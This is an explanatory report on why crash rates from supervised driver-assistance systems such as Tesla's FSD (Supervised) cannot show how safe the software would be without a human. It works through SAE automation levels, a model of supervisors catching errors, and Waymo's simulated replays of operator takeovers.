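# Can driver-assistance crash statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers?

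## Driver assistance, driverless cars and the safety claim

Driver-assistance software steers, brakes and accelerates a car while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over. In a driverless car, software does all of the driving, and nobody aboard is responsible for it. Carmakers sell driver assistance to the public, while driverless cars mostly work as taxis in a limited number of cities.

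Companies publish crash figures for both driver assistance and driverless cars. The best known come from Tesla, which calculates that cars using its driver assistance go eight or nine times as far between serious crashes as the average American vehicle. Tesla's executives have presented such figures as proof that the software is already safer than human drivers. That is hard to infer from the figures, because a human was supervising the software.

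### Who does the driving

Engineers and regulators describe driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, which the standards body SAE International publishes as J3016. The level depends on how much of the driving the human still does. This includes steering, braking and accelerating, as well as watching for other cars, people and hazards and responding to them. The level also depends on whether the human must take over when the software cannot continue.

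At Level 2, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human must keep watching the road. SAE's chart, reprinted in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), states, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems and, despite its name, so is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised).

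A system's level of automation does not depend on how capable its software is. Tesla argues in *Article 39*, the dossier with which it sought European approval for FSD (Supervised), that a system can navigate a complicated city and still be Level 2, because the level depends on who is responsible. The driver decides when to switch the system on, supervises it, and intervenes when necessary. The car monitors the driver's attention and slows to a stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings.

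Level 3 falls between driver assistance and driverless cars. The software drives without constant supervision in specified conditions, but a human must sit in the driver's seat and take over when prompted. Such cars are very rare, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. From Level 3 upward, SAE's chart no longer describes the person as driving. The version reproduced in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reads, "You are not driving when these automated driving features are engaged".

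In a Level 4 car, the software does all the driving under set conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city. If something goes wrong, it must bring the car to a safe stop without relying on a person. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs Level 4 cars. A Level 5 car would drive itself on any road in any conditions, but none exists.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
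|---|---|---|---|
| Steers, brakes, accelerates | Software | Software, in set conditions | Software, in set conditions |
| Watches the road | Human, constantly | Software | Software |
| Copes when the software cannot continue | Human, at any moment | Human, when the system asks | Software, by reaching a safe stop |
| Examples | FSD (Supervised), Super Cruise, BlueCruise | Very few cars | Waymo; Tesla's Robotaxi without a monitor, by Tesla's own classification |

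Automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings are classified as Level 0 because they help only momentarily and leave the driving to the person. A "human driver" in a crash comparison may therefore have substantial electronic help.

### One company, both kinds of driving

Tesla's Robotaxi shows that a fleet's label is a poor guide to who was driving. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a paid safety monitor in the front passenger seat and other staff watching remotely, all able to take control. Tesla began removing the monitors from the cars on 22 January 2026, but reporters still saw some of them that spring, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026). Miles with a monitor aboard are supervised, like an owner's miles with FSD (Supervised), so only the remaining miles can count as driverless.

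The press has confused supervised with driverless driving, to Tesla's disadvantage. The Next Web's *Musk says the ‘acid test’ for Tesla’s self-driving is sleeping through your commute* (2026) presented 14 crashes over roughly 800,000 Robotaxi miles, through February 2026, as the record of Tesla's "actual driverless fleet". But monitors rode in those cars for nearly all of that period. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post highly critical of Tesla, reviewed the company's crash reports and found that the first driverless crashes occurred in May. The 14 crashes therefore happened under supervision, so they don't measure how safe the software is without it, and neither do Tesla's own flattering figures.

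Remote staff also complicate the question of who is driving. Under J3016, a remote worker who only advises the software is giving assistance, and the software is still the driver, but one who steers, brakes and accelerates is driving the car. Motorhead found five Robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving, and Tesla had reported all five as having its automated system engaged. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders in December 2026 that staff move stuck cars remotely.

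Crashes under supervision and crashes in driverless operation need separate records, even when the software is related. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) shares a codebase with Robotaxi, which runs a modified version. *Building a World of Amazing Abundance* (2026), a Tesla page for shareholders, lists 1.74 million paying FSD (Supervised) customers alongside a Robotaxi fleet that includes cars with no steering wheel or pedals. These links could lead a reader to treat one product's record as a forecast for the other. Waymo's cars have also run both with and without supervision. Of the 89 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 that IIHS judged serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 under supervision.

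### Crash rates and miles per crash

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the exposure, meaning the amount of driving in which crashes could have happened. Exposure usually comes in miles, and because crashes are rare, analysts tend to state the rate per million miles. Tesla prefers the same fraction upside down, miles per crash:

crash rate = crashes ÷ miles

miles per crash = miles ÷ crashes = 1 ÷ crash rate

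In early 2026, Tesla's estimate for the whole United States was nearly 5 million "major collisions" over about 3.3 trillion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Dividing the miles by the collisions gives 660,000 miles per collision, or about 1.52 collisions per million miles. There is a serious mismatch between this estimate, which is based on tow-away crashes, and Tesla's count for its own fleet, where a major collision is one in which an airbag or another one-use restraint fires.

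By May 2026 Tesla's figure for FSD (Supervised) was 5.3 million miles per major collision, or 0.19 major collisions per million miles. By that figure, these cars went eight times as far between collisions, which is the same as having 88% fewer collisions per mile.

How large a change looks depends on whether it is stated as a multiple or a percentage. "Ten times" means 90% fewer crashes and "seven times" means 86% fewer, so a company that lowers its claim from ten to seven seems to make a large change in the multiple but a small one in the percentage. The crash rate implied by "seven times" is in fact 43% higher than the rate implied by "ten times". "Seven times fewer", a common phrase in this debate, can only mean one-seventh as many.

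### Where the American numbers come from

To say that any of these rates is good or bad takes a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers against which to compare the system. In the United States the crashes and the miles come from separate sources. Five federal ones recur throughout the debate:

- The Standing General Order (SGO), in force since 2021, makes companies report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when a Level 2 or more automated system was running at the time or shortly before, but it does not make them report mileage.
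- The Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) is NHTSA's national sample of crashes that the police recorded, most of which damaged property and injured nobody.
- The Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS) samples police-reported crashes in which a tow truck took away at least one passenger vehicle.
- The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) is a census, with no sampling, of fatal crashes across the country.
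- The Federal Highway Administration publishes yearly estimates of the miles that all vehicles travel, which supply the exposure for most national benchmarks.

These sources cover crashes of very different severity, from a dented bumper to a death. Tesla acknowledges this difference in its notes on method, where it explains why it chose CISS over CRSS and FARS for its national average. A benchmark built from one source can be several times higher than one built from another, even when people drive the same way.

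### How Tesla has put the claim

Tesla has published versions of this comparison for years. In April 2023 it reported 0.18 crashes per million miles with Autopilot (its simpler system, used mostly on highways), 0.31 with FSD off the highway, and 1.53 for the average American vehicle (The Driven, *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD*, 2023). By May 2024 the headline claim was "eight times safer", as Barontini put it in *Tesla* (2024).

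The most quoted version of the claim dates from July 2025, a month after the Robotaxi launch. On an earnings call, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, described "A car on FSD being 10x safer" and compared the subscription to hiring a personal chauffeur for a few dollars a day. Tesla's figure for the quarter that had just ended was one crash per 6.69 million miles, according to Fortune (2026). That figure covered driving with Autopilot technology, so the claim about FSD rested partly on data from the highway system.

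Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, repeated the tenfold claim at the November 2025 shareholder meeting. At the same meeting, Musk showed a chart with the figure "85% less crashes". It used a revised method that excluded Autopilot and counted only FSD. Tesla's new safety page that month gave the result as seven times fewer major collisions, seven times fewer minor ones and five times fewer off the highway, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). At the annual meeting on 3 December 2026, the corresponding multiples were nine, seven and six, according to Sina Auto's Chinese-language report *特斯拉股东大会* (2026).

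Four editions of the figures show how much their inputs have varied. The first comes from The Driven's report, and the others come from Kothari's *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts* (2024), Hareyan, and Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Edition | Software in use | Miles per crash with software | Miles per crash, US average | Multiple | Fewer crashes per mile |
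|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Autopilot, mostly highway | 5.6 million | 650,000 | 8.5 | 88% |
| Third quarter 2024 | Autopilot | 7.08 million | 670,000 | 10.6 | 91% |
| Third quarter 2025 | Autopilot or FSD (Supervised) | 6.36 million | 702,000 | 9.1 | 89% |
| May 2026 | FSD (Supervised) | 5.3 million | 660,000 | 8.0 | 88% |

Tesla changed which software it counted, and the software it counted later is mostly used in different places, so the rows are not comparable over time. The fall from 7.08 to 5.3 million miles does not show that the software got worse.

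Alongside the claim, Tesla warns drivers in the small print of its FSD website that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla sold the product as "Full Self-Driving Capability" from 2016 to early 2024 and added "(Supervised)" to the name in March 2024. In a letter to NHTSA published in June (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal contrasted the warning with the executives' statements and asked whether the agency had ever checked the statistics.

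### Two questions

The warning and the claim can both be true, provided the claim is an answer to the right question. There are two that people tend to run together:

1. Does a car with software and a supervising human crash less than a human driving alone?
2. Would the software crash less than a human if nobody supervised it?

Crash statistics for supervised driving reflect the driver and the software together. As Carrier Management put it, Tesla is comparing the average human driver with another human driver who happens to be using FSD. That comparison should matter to insurers and to anyone deciding whether to pay for driver assistance. Tesla's most careful wording is limited to this supervised use. On its safety page, as quoted by Tesla North, the company promises a lower likelihood of collision when FSD is engaged and "under your active supervision".

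The driverless question is how safe the software is without a human driver. It matters to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis and to anyone who might cross the road in front of one. Waymo's record is directly relevant because its cars have driven tens of millions of miles with nobody in them to take over from the software, and IIHS found far fewer crashes per mile than among human drivers. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a July 2026 statement by Tesla's AI chief that is relevant for the same reason, whatever one thinks of the sample size.

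Findings about the safety of supervised systems do not carry over to driverless cars. A human who catches the software's mistakes makes the pair perform better than the software would alone. But IIHS points out that supervising is monotonous, that attention flags, and that many drivers trust the technology too much, so the pair can also do worse than the better of the two would alone. In its European dossier, Tesla attributes the low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over, and objects to any assessment of FSD (Supervised) based only on how well the system executes its maneuvers.

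In November 2025, Musk told shareholders that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while FSD drove, and would allow it within a month or two after looking closely at the safety statistics. Those statistics came from drivers whom Tesla requires to watch the road, but he was using them to judge whether drivers could look away. By late May 2026, Tesla had still not allowed texting.

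## Why a crash rate under supervision does not measure the system alone

When a supervising driver corrects a dangerous mistake in time, no collision follows, and the crash statistics contain no trace of the mistake. With nobody supervising, the same mistake would have ended in a crash. A small model shows how much this matters. It has three quantities:

- *e* is the rate of software errors that would cause a major collision if nobody corrected them.
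- *r* is the share of those errors that the human catches.
- *b* is the rate of all other major collisions, for instance when another driver runs into the car at a red light.

The human misses a share 1 − *r* of the dangerous errors, so the two crash rates are:

supervised rate = *e*(1 − *r*) + *b*

driverless rate ≈ *e* + *b*

The term *e*(1 − *r*) comes from the literature on road testing. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) treats the test car and its safety driver as one system. The system's failure rate includes the software's failure rate, *e*, multiplied by the rate at which the safety driver fails to deal with those failures, 1 − *r*.

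Subtracting one line from the other leaves *er*, the rate at which humans prevent major collisions. Crash statistics cannot show this rate because they don't record prevented collisions. They show only the supervised rate, which gives one equation with three unknowns. A low supervised rate may come from software that rarely makes dangerous errors, or from worse software supervised by people who are good at catching its errors.

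### A worked example

In July 2026, Tesla's US figures were one major collision per 5.5 million miles with FSD (Supervised) and one per 2.2 million miles in Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026). Both figures have problems of their own, but this example uses them as reported.

One collision per 5.5 million miles is 0.18 per million. Tesla does not publish how many of those collisions began with a software error that the driver missed. If we assume, just to keep the arithmetic simple, that a third of them did, those collisions account for 0.06 per million miles, which leaves 0.12 for *b*.

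If humans catch half of the dangerous errors, the 0.06 they miss is the other half, so *e* is 0.12. If they catch 90%, the 0.06 is a tenth of the errors, so *e* is 0.6. If they catch 99%, *e* is 6.

| Share of errors humans catch | Dangerous software errors per million miles | Supervised collisions per million miles | Driverless collisions per million miles | Driverless miles per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
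| 50% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 4.2 million |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 1.4 million |
| 99% | 6.00 | 0.18 | 6.12 | 163,000 |

The supervised crash rate is the same in every case, but the driverless rate varies by a factor of about 25. If two systems have the same crash rate under supervision, the one with better supervisors has worse software.

Manually driven Teslas have one major collision per 2.2 million miles, or 0.45 per million. The driverless car in the example has a lower rate only if humans catch fewer than about 82% of the dangerous errors. The threshold rises to about 96% against Tesla's much weaker benchmark, the US average of one collision per 660,000 miles. It also depends on the assumed share of collisions caused by missed software errors. Against manually driven Teslas, the threshold is 93% if these errors cause 0.02 collisions per million miles, and 70% if they cause 0.12.

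One owner's experience can't show which row of the table is right. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) observes that a car with FSD (Supervised) usually does all of the driving without intervention. The driver may still be preventing crashes, because even at six dangerous errors per million miles, the worst rate in the table, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter one only about every 14 years. The Next Web mentions an unverified claim that an owner drove 52,000 miles without taking over. Even if the claim is true, software with that error rate would cover the same distance without a dangerous error nearly three times in four.

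### Supervisors who cause crashes

The model so far lets humans prevent crashes but never cause them. In reality a nervous driver may brake hard with a truck close behind, or swerve away from something that the software was already avoiding. If *w* is the rate of major collisions that wrong interventions cause, then:

supervised rate = *e*(1 − *r*) + *b* + *w*

driverless rate ≈ *e* + *b*

Removing the human now eliminates *w* but brings back the *er* collisions that the human was preventing, so the driverless car is safer than the supervised one if *w* is larger than *er*. This is a valid objection to the simple model, and it means the supervised rate isn't necessarily the best the software could achieve.

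The estimate can change only so much, however, because *w* is part of the supervised rate, which is only 0.18. In the extreme case, wrong interventions caused every collision in the example that missed software errors did not, so *w* is 0.12 and *b* is zero. The threshold against manually driven Teslas then rises from 82% to 87%. If humans catch 90% of dangerous errors, the driverless car has a major collision every 1.7 million miles instead of every 1.4 million. If they catch 99%, the change is negligible.

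Some evidence suggests that switching between software and human control is risky. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites an earlier study of 114 automated-vehicle crashes in California's records. The most common scenarios were rear-end collisions at intersections and crashes in which the driver had initiated a switch. The drivers did not necessarily cause those crashes, because a driver who sees a collision coming may take over too late to prevent it.

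Tesla's totals have the same ambiguity. Tesla counts a collision against FSD (Supervised) if the software was active at any point in the five seconds before it. The total can therefore include both crashes that the driver intervened too late to prevent and crashes that the driver's intervention caused, without distinguishing between them.

### Supervisors who aren't paying attention

Another reply is that many drivers hardly supervise at all. If they are looking at their phones, they can't be catching many errors, so the low crash rate must be mostly due to the software. This inference is valid, because the supervised and driverless rates are equal when *r* is zero.

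The reply works only if *r* is low, and general inattention doesn't establish that, because *r* is a share only of the errors that would otherwise cause a major collision. A driver may glance away on an empty highway and still look up for a difficult left turn, where a dangerous error may be more likely. Tesla would also have trouble making this argument, since its European dossier partly credits attentive drivers for the low collision rates, and the more collisions those drivers prevent, the less of the crash record can be credited to the software.

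The value of *r* is also unlikely to stay fixed as the software improves. Koopman and Osyk warn that supervision becomes harder as the software matures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) write in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that better software probably makes drivers less able to step in when needed, because they lose track of what is happening around the car and trust the car too much to believe it needs help.

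The supervised and driverless crash rates can move in opposite directions if drivers pay less attention as the software improves. Suppose an update cuts dangerous errors from 0.6 to 0.3 per million miles, but drivers relax and catch 70% of them instead of 90%. Missed errors rise from 0.06 to 0.09 per million miles, and the supervised crash rate rises from 0.18 to 0.21. The driverless crash rate falls from 0.72 to 0.42. Anyone who judged the update by the supervised rate would wrongly conclude that it had made the software worse.

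The supervised crash rate can also fall without the software itself becoming any safer. If Tesla made its attention monitoring stricter and drivers caught 95% of the original errors, the rate would fall to 0.15 major collisions per million miles, or one per 6.7 million miles.

### Billions of miles

Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) in May 2026. According to Electrek, Musk had said in January that safe unsupervised driving needed about that much data, though he had earlier suggested that 6 billion miles would be enough.

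The mileage could help in two different ways, one of which is training. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that developers can use interventions from a large fleet to teach the software where it went wrong. More supervised driving may therefore reduce *e*, which would make a driverless car safer, but this doesn't mean that anyone knows what *e* is.

For measuring the crash rate, extra miles mostly refine a number that is already precise. Tesla's European dossier lists 382 major collisions over about 1.91 billion miles of FSD (Supervised) driving in North America between January and October 2025, all in cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer. That is 0.20 collisions per million miles, with a 95% margin of error of about 10% either way. Ten times as many miles at the same rate would cut the margin to about 3%.

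More miles of the same kind would not narrow the 25-fold range in the worked example, because different values of *e* and *r* produce the same observations, however many there are. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Even if the supervised rate were known to be exactly 0.18, every row of the table would still be possible.

Large totals also combine many versions of the software. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can improve over the years and still get worse with a particular update. The decision to remove the driver concerns one version, usually a recent one, and a good record for earlier versions does not guarantee that this one is safe.

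To recover *er*, researchers need a record of what people did to prevent crashes, which mileage counts don't provide, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Waymo has attempted this with counterfactual simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulating the few seconds after a trained operator took control, as though the software had kept driving.

### Fewer interventions

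Tesla has a better reply than citing miles driven. It argues in its dossier that collision rates have fallen even as drivers have disengaged the software less often. Tesla takes this as a sign that FSD (Supervised) is becoming safer while people rely on it more. On urban collector roads, for example, major collisions per mile fell by 43% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025.

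In the model, if we ignore wrong interventions, the driverless crash rate is the supervised crash rate plus *er*, the rate of crashes that interventions prevent. If both fell, the driverless rate would fall too. A count of disengagements would then be very useful, provided it tracked the interventions that prevented major collisions.

The total number of interventions probably doesn't show how often drivers prevent serious crashes, because those interventions are such a small part of the total. The Next Web puts the average distance between interventions at around 25 miles, or 40,000 per million miles. In the worked example, if humans catch 99% of dangerous errors, they prevent about six major collisions per million miles, or one for every 6,700 interventions. If they catch 90%, they prevent about one for every 74,000. If drivers put up with more awkward merges, total interventions could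 halve, which would look like excellent progress, even while the number that prevented serious crashes doubled.

Zhao and colleagues reject disengagement rates as a measure of safety. Drivers step in when there is no danger, because they distrust the software in an unfamiliar situation or find the ride uncomfortable. They also fail to notice real dangers that, by luck, cause no harm. The researchers warn that measuring safety this way gives companies a reason to improve the rate without making their systems safer.

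Tesla has also tried to reduce the human contribution. It trains its engineering drivers in Europe to use FSD (Supervised) with as little input as possible, and says that measures from these drives, such as turn-signal use, show the system's "true performance". This approach is reasonable for turn signals, and by using it Tesla effectively admits that ordinary owners' input affects their results. It works much less well for collisions, because an engineering driver who sees a crash coming still has to prevent it.

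These cars covered more than 793,000 miles with no collisions that Tesla attributed to the software's performance. At the supervised rate in the worked example, the expected number of major collisions from all causes over that distance is 0.14. Zero was by far the most likely result, whether the humans caught half of the dangerous errors or nearly all of them.

### Other crashes can change too

The driverless rate is only about *e* + *b* because removing the human may also change *b*. A supervised car that gets confused can hand over to the person in the driver's seat, who drives on. A driverless car may have to stop where it is, and if that is in a traffic lane, other people may hit it. Senator Markey's office complains in its letter that NHTSA's crash data leave out sudden unplanned stops and frozen vehicles that block emergency crews. Such events can endanger people even when the car hits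 nothing.

Remote driving adds another source of crashes. Motorhead found five Robotaxi crashes with a remote operator at the controls. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Three of the five happened after Tesla began removing its monitors. Motorhead found no such crash among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, so the risk comes from how a particular fleet is run and does not apply to every driverless car.

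The crash rate also depends on the routes driven. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that drivers are likely to use FSD (Supervised) on the easier miles, whereas a driverless taxi has to go where its passengers want within its service area. In Tesla's 2025 data, 63% of FSD (Supervised) miles were on highways. Excluding those miles raises the major collision rate from 0.20 to 0.34 per million miles, with the same software and people still supervising it. A city taxi service could therefore have a different *b* and a different *e* because of its routes alone.

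Some changes would favor the driverless car. Its operator can keep it away from roads and weather it handles badly, and nobody on board can grab the wheel at the wrong moment. How much any of this matters depends on the software. If humans catch half of the errors in the worked example, doubling *b* cuts the driverless car's distance between major collisions from 4.2 million to 2.8 million miles. If they catch 99%, doubling *b* barely changes the distance, because software errors cause nearly all the crashes.

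### What the supervised rate does measure

Supervised crash rates are still useful for judging how well the human and the software perform together under the conditions in which people use the software, because this does not require knowing which of them prevented each crash.

By Tesla's figures, its cars go 2.5 times as far between major collisions with FSD (Supervised) as they do when driven manually with active safety features on. Tesla calls this comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one available, but its European dossier describes the results as observational associations, not causal estimates. Koopman thinks a like-for-like comparison could find FSD (Supervised) more dangerous than driving without it, though it also might not.

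Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reports that Tesla published crash results from 63 million miles of European customer driving to support its application for EU-wide approval. The application is for a supervised system, so a supervised crash rate is the right thing for European regulators to examine.

High crash rates under supervision also need careful interpretation. If supervisors never cause crashes and *b* stays the same, the driverless rate can't be lower than the supervised rate, so a poor supervised record is stronger evidence against the software than a good one is for it. But the 14 supervised Robotaxi crashes may include some that a supervisor caused or that no driver could have avoided.

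The result also depends on how people supervise. The software in the worked example makes 0.6 dangerous errors per million miles. If Tesla let drivers text, as Musk proposed, and the share of errors they caught fell from 90% to 50%, the supervised rate would rise from 0.18 to 0.42 major collisions per million miles. Even with a human still in the driver's seat, the car would go 2.4 million miles between major collisions, hardly farther than a Tesla with a person driving.

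## Whether the human supervisor's contribution can be measured and subtracted

If a company could measure the rate at which supervising humans prevent crashes, it could add that rate to the supervised crash rate to estimate the driverless one. To measure this, the company could count interventions, judge which were necessary, or replay them in simulation to see what the software would have done alone.

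### Counting and judging interventions

The best-known counts of disengagements, the moments when automated driving stopped and a person took over, come from California, which for years required companies testing self-driving cars to report them. The state's definition covered only certain safety-relevant disengagements, according to a footnote in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, so companies had to decide which ones qualified. Two companies with equally good cars could report different totals because they applied the definition differently, tested on different roads, or told their operators to be more or less cautious.

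Even a complete count of disengagements would be a poor measure of danger. Using a broader definition of disengagement than California's, Waymo simulated what would have happened without each takeover, and more than 99.9% of the disengagements led to no contact. Takeovers avoided a contact only 27 times in 6.1 million miles, which implies at least 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles on average.

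The obvious remedy is to have people pick out the takeovers that mattered. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made similar judgments about crashes in *Rise of the machines*. They read reports of 977 incidents involving Level 4 cars and decided, among other things, whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. The paper concludes that this method is unsustainable as fleets grow.

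Interventions are harder to judge than crashes because a good supervisor acts before the danger is obvious. There are also far more of them. If owners intervene about every 25 miles, they intervened about 400 million times in Tesla's first 10 billion miles with FSD (Supervised).

### Waymo's replay of 6.1 million miles

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, by Schwall and four colleagues at Waymo, is the fullest attempt at the replay method. It covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, plus 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. It lists every contact between a car and anything else, however light, and every contact that would probably have happened if the operator had not taken over.

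For each takeover, Waymo worked through up to four steps:

1. It gave its driving software the car's recorded position, speed, acceleration and sensor data, and simulated the next few seconds. It used the version that had been running in the car, because newer versions had already benefited from the 2019 disengagements.
2. It checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user.
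3. If the paths overlapped, it replaced the other party's recorded movements with a model of how a person would try to avoid the collision, including a reaction time and limits on braking and swerving.
4. If the two still touched, it estimated the severity from the object hit, the speed and the angle.

The third step is necessary because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, and the operator takes over and keeps going. In the replay, the car slows down and the vehicle behind follows its recorded path through it, though a real driver would probably have braked.

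Waymo's cars came into actual contact with something 20 times. In another 27 cases, contact occurred only in the simulation of what would have happened without the operator's takeover, which makes 47 events in total. The paper's summary lists 18 actual and 29 simulated events because Waymo classified two of the actual contacts by their simulated severity, which was moderately worse without the operator's intervention.

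The distinction affects the count of crashes the humans prevented. Dividing 29 by 47 gives 62%, but the operators softened two of those 29 contacts without preventing them, so they prevented 27 of 47, or 57%. One of the 20 real contacts involved a driverless car, so the figure for supervised driving alone is 27 of 46, or 59%.

Those 46 events amount to 7.5 contacts per million miles, of which only 3.1 actually happened. Using the supervised record to measure the software alone would have underestimated its contact rate by a factor of 2.4.

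The airbag-level events are closest to Tesla's major collisions, although Waymo counted airbag deployments in any vehicle involved. Supervised driving had seven such events, five of which reached that severity only in simulation. The operators' share is therefore 71%, but with so few events the 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 96%.

None of these percentages is *r*, the share of dangerous software errors that humans catch, because the denominator includes every contact that would have happened without the operator. Nearly all of the 47 events involved a traffic violation or another mistake by another road user. In four simulated contacts, for example, a driver tried to pass a Waymo car on the right while it was signaling and slowing for a right turn. The prevented contacts have to be added back, but this doesn't require *r* because the replay estimates them directly.

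### How far to trust a replay

One of the five simulated airbag-level collisions depends on an assumption about the other driver. Late at night, a car came toward a Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle brakes to a complete stop and the other car hits it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve, but if that driver would have swerved in time, the operator did not prevent a collision.

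The error can also go the other way. Waymo's model gives each simulated person a single, fixed response, so a replay may end harmlessly where a distracted driver would have hit the car. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and suggest assigning probabilities to a range of responses. Their behavior models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check the results by running the same simulations.

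The replay can't be used to judge how often the worst crashes would happen. No actual or simulated event was severe enough for Waymo to expect serious injuries, and the researchers say 6.1 million miles is too few to draw conclusions.

The best test of the method is to compare its estimate with the number of contacts when cars drive without a supervisor. At the estimated rate of 7.5 contacts per million miles, Waymo should have had about half a contact in its 65,000 driverless miles. It had one, which is consistent with the estimate but also with a rate several times higher or lower.

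Victor, Kusano and colleagues later provided a somewhat better test in *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*. They examined Waymo's first million driverless miles and found two collisions comparable to those in CISS, the federal sample of tow-away crashes. The Phoenix replay implied about 1.1 airbag-level events per million miles. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but a tow-away crash doesn't always set off an airbag, and some of the driverless miles were in California.

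Waymo used simulated replays along with other evidence to decide when its cars were ready. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor actual driving is sufficient by itself for a confident decision. Once the company had millions of driverless miles, its researchers could avoid the subtraction. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues excluded every crash with a human supervisor behind the wheel because that person's contribution is difficult to separate from the software's.

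Outside researchers see the same difficulty. The *RAVE Checklist* by Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), a set of recommendations from researchers in industry, insurance and universities, recommends that studies state whether a human operator was present. It also warns that the mere presence of a driver who can take over complicates an evaluation.

Comparing one fleet's supervised crashes with another fleet's driverless crashes doesn't isolate the supervisor's contribution. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that supervised test cars in San Francisco crashed about as often per mile as human drivers, while Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often. This doesn't show that removing the human made the cars safer, because the supervised figure combined several companies' cars and the researchers suspected that it included less mature systems.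 Subtracting one crash rate from the other only makes sense when both come from the same system, preferably running the same version of its software.

### From Waymo's operators to Tesla's owners

Waymo's result may not apply to Tesla, whose figure for FSD (Supervised) is 5.5 million miles per major collision. If it did apply, and humans had prevented 59% of the collisions that would otherwise have happened, the figure without them would be 41% of that distance, or about 2.3 million miles. The table repeats the calculation for each way of counting Waymo's events.

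| Waymo events counted | Share prevented | Implied driverless miles per major collision for Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| 29 of 47, including two that operators only softened | 62% | 2.1 million |
| 27 of 47 | 57% | 2.3 million |
| 27 of 46, supervised driving only | 59% | 2.3 million |
| 5 of 7, supervised driving, airbag-level only | 71% | 1.6 million |

Compared with the 2.2 million miles for manually driven Teslas, a driverless Tesla comes out slightly better if the share is 57% or 59%, slightly worse if it is 62%, and clearly worse if it is 71%. Classifying two 2019 contacts in Phoenix differently can change the result.

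A better reason not to do the calculation is that Waymo's operators were not typical drivers. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and the dangers of fatigue, set strict rules on phones, and continually monitored them for drowsiness. Their only job was to watch the road and the software. Schwall and colleagues expected them to be better at avoiding collisions than people driving normally, and warned that their performance does not predict how the general population would do.

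Waymo's figures also come from a different system and different driving conditions than Tesla's. They cover Waymo's 2019 software on Phoenix-area roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, excluding heavy rain and dust storms. Most of the FSD (Supervised) miles in Tesla's 2025 data were on highways.

Most of Waymo's contacts were also far milder than a major collision. Waymo expected no injury in 30 of the 47, and one contact was a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. A supervisor who can prevent a bump at walking pace may not prevent a collision at 70 mph, where there is less time to react. But the supervisor may instead do better at high speed, because the danger is easier to take seriously.

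The Waymo figure could be too high or too low for car owners. Owners are probably less vigilant than trained operators, which would lower the share of collisions they prevent. But if their software makes more dangerous errors, they have more collisions to prevent, and the share could be higher.

### How well ordinary drivers supervise

Estimating the owners' contribution separately would require knowing how often they notice that something is about to go wrong. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, studied this with videos drivers had posted online. They selected 277 clips in which automated driving went wrong without a serious crash, such as when the car weaved in its lane, changed lanes dangerously, braked at the last moment or ran a red light. More than 400 survey participants watched the approach to an incident and rated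 the risk. Two-thirds did not recognize the situation as risky before the incident happened.

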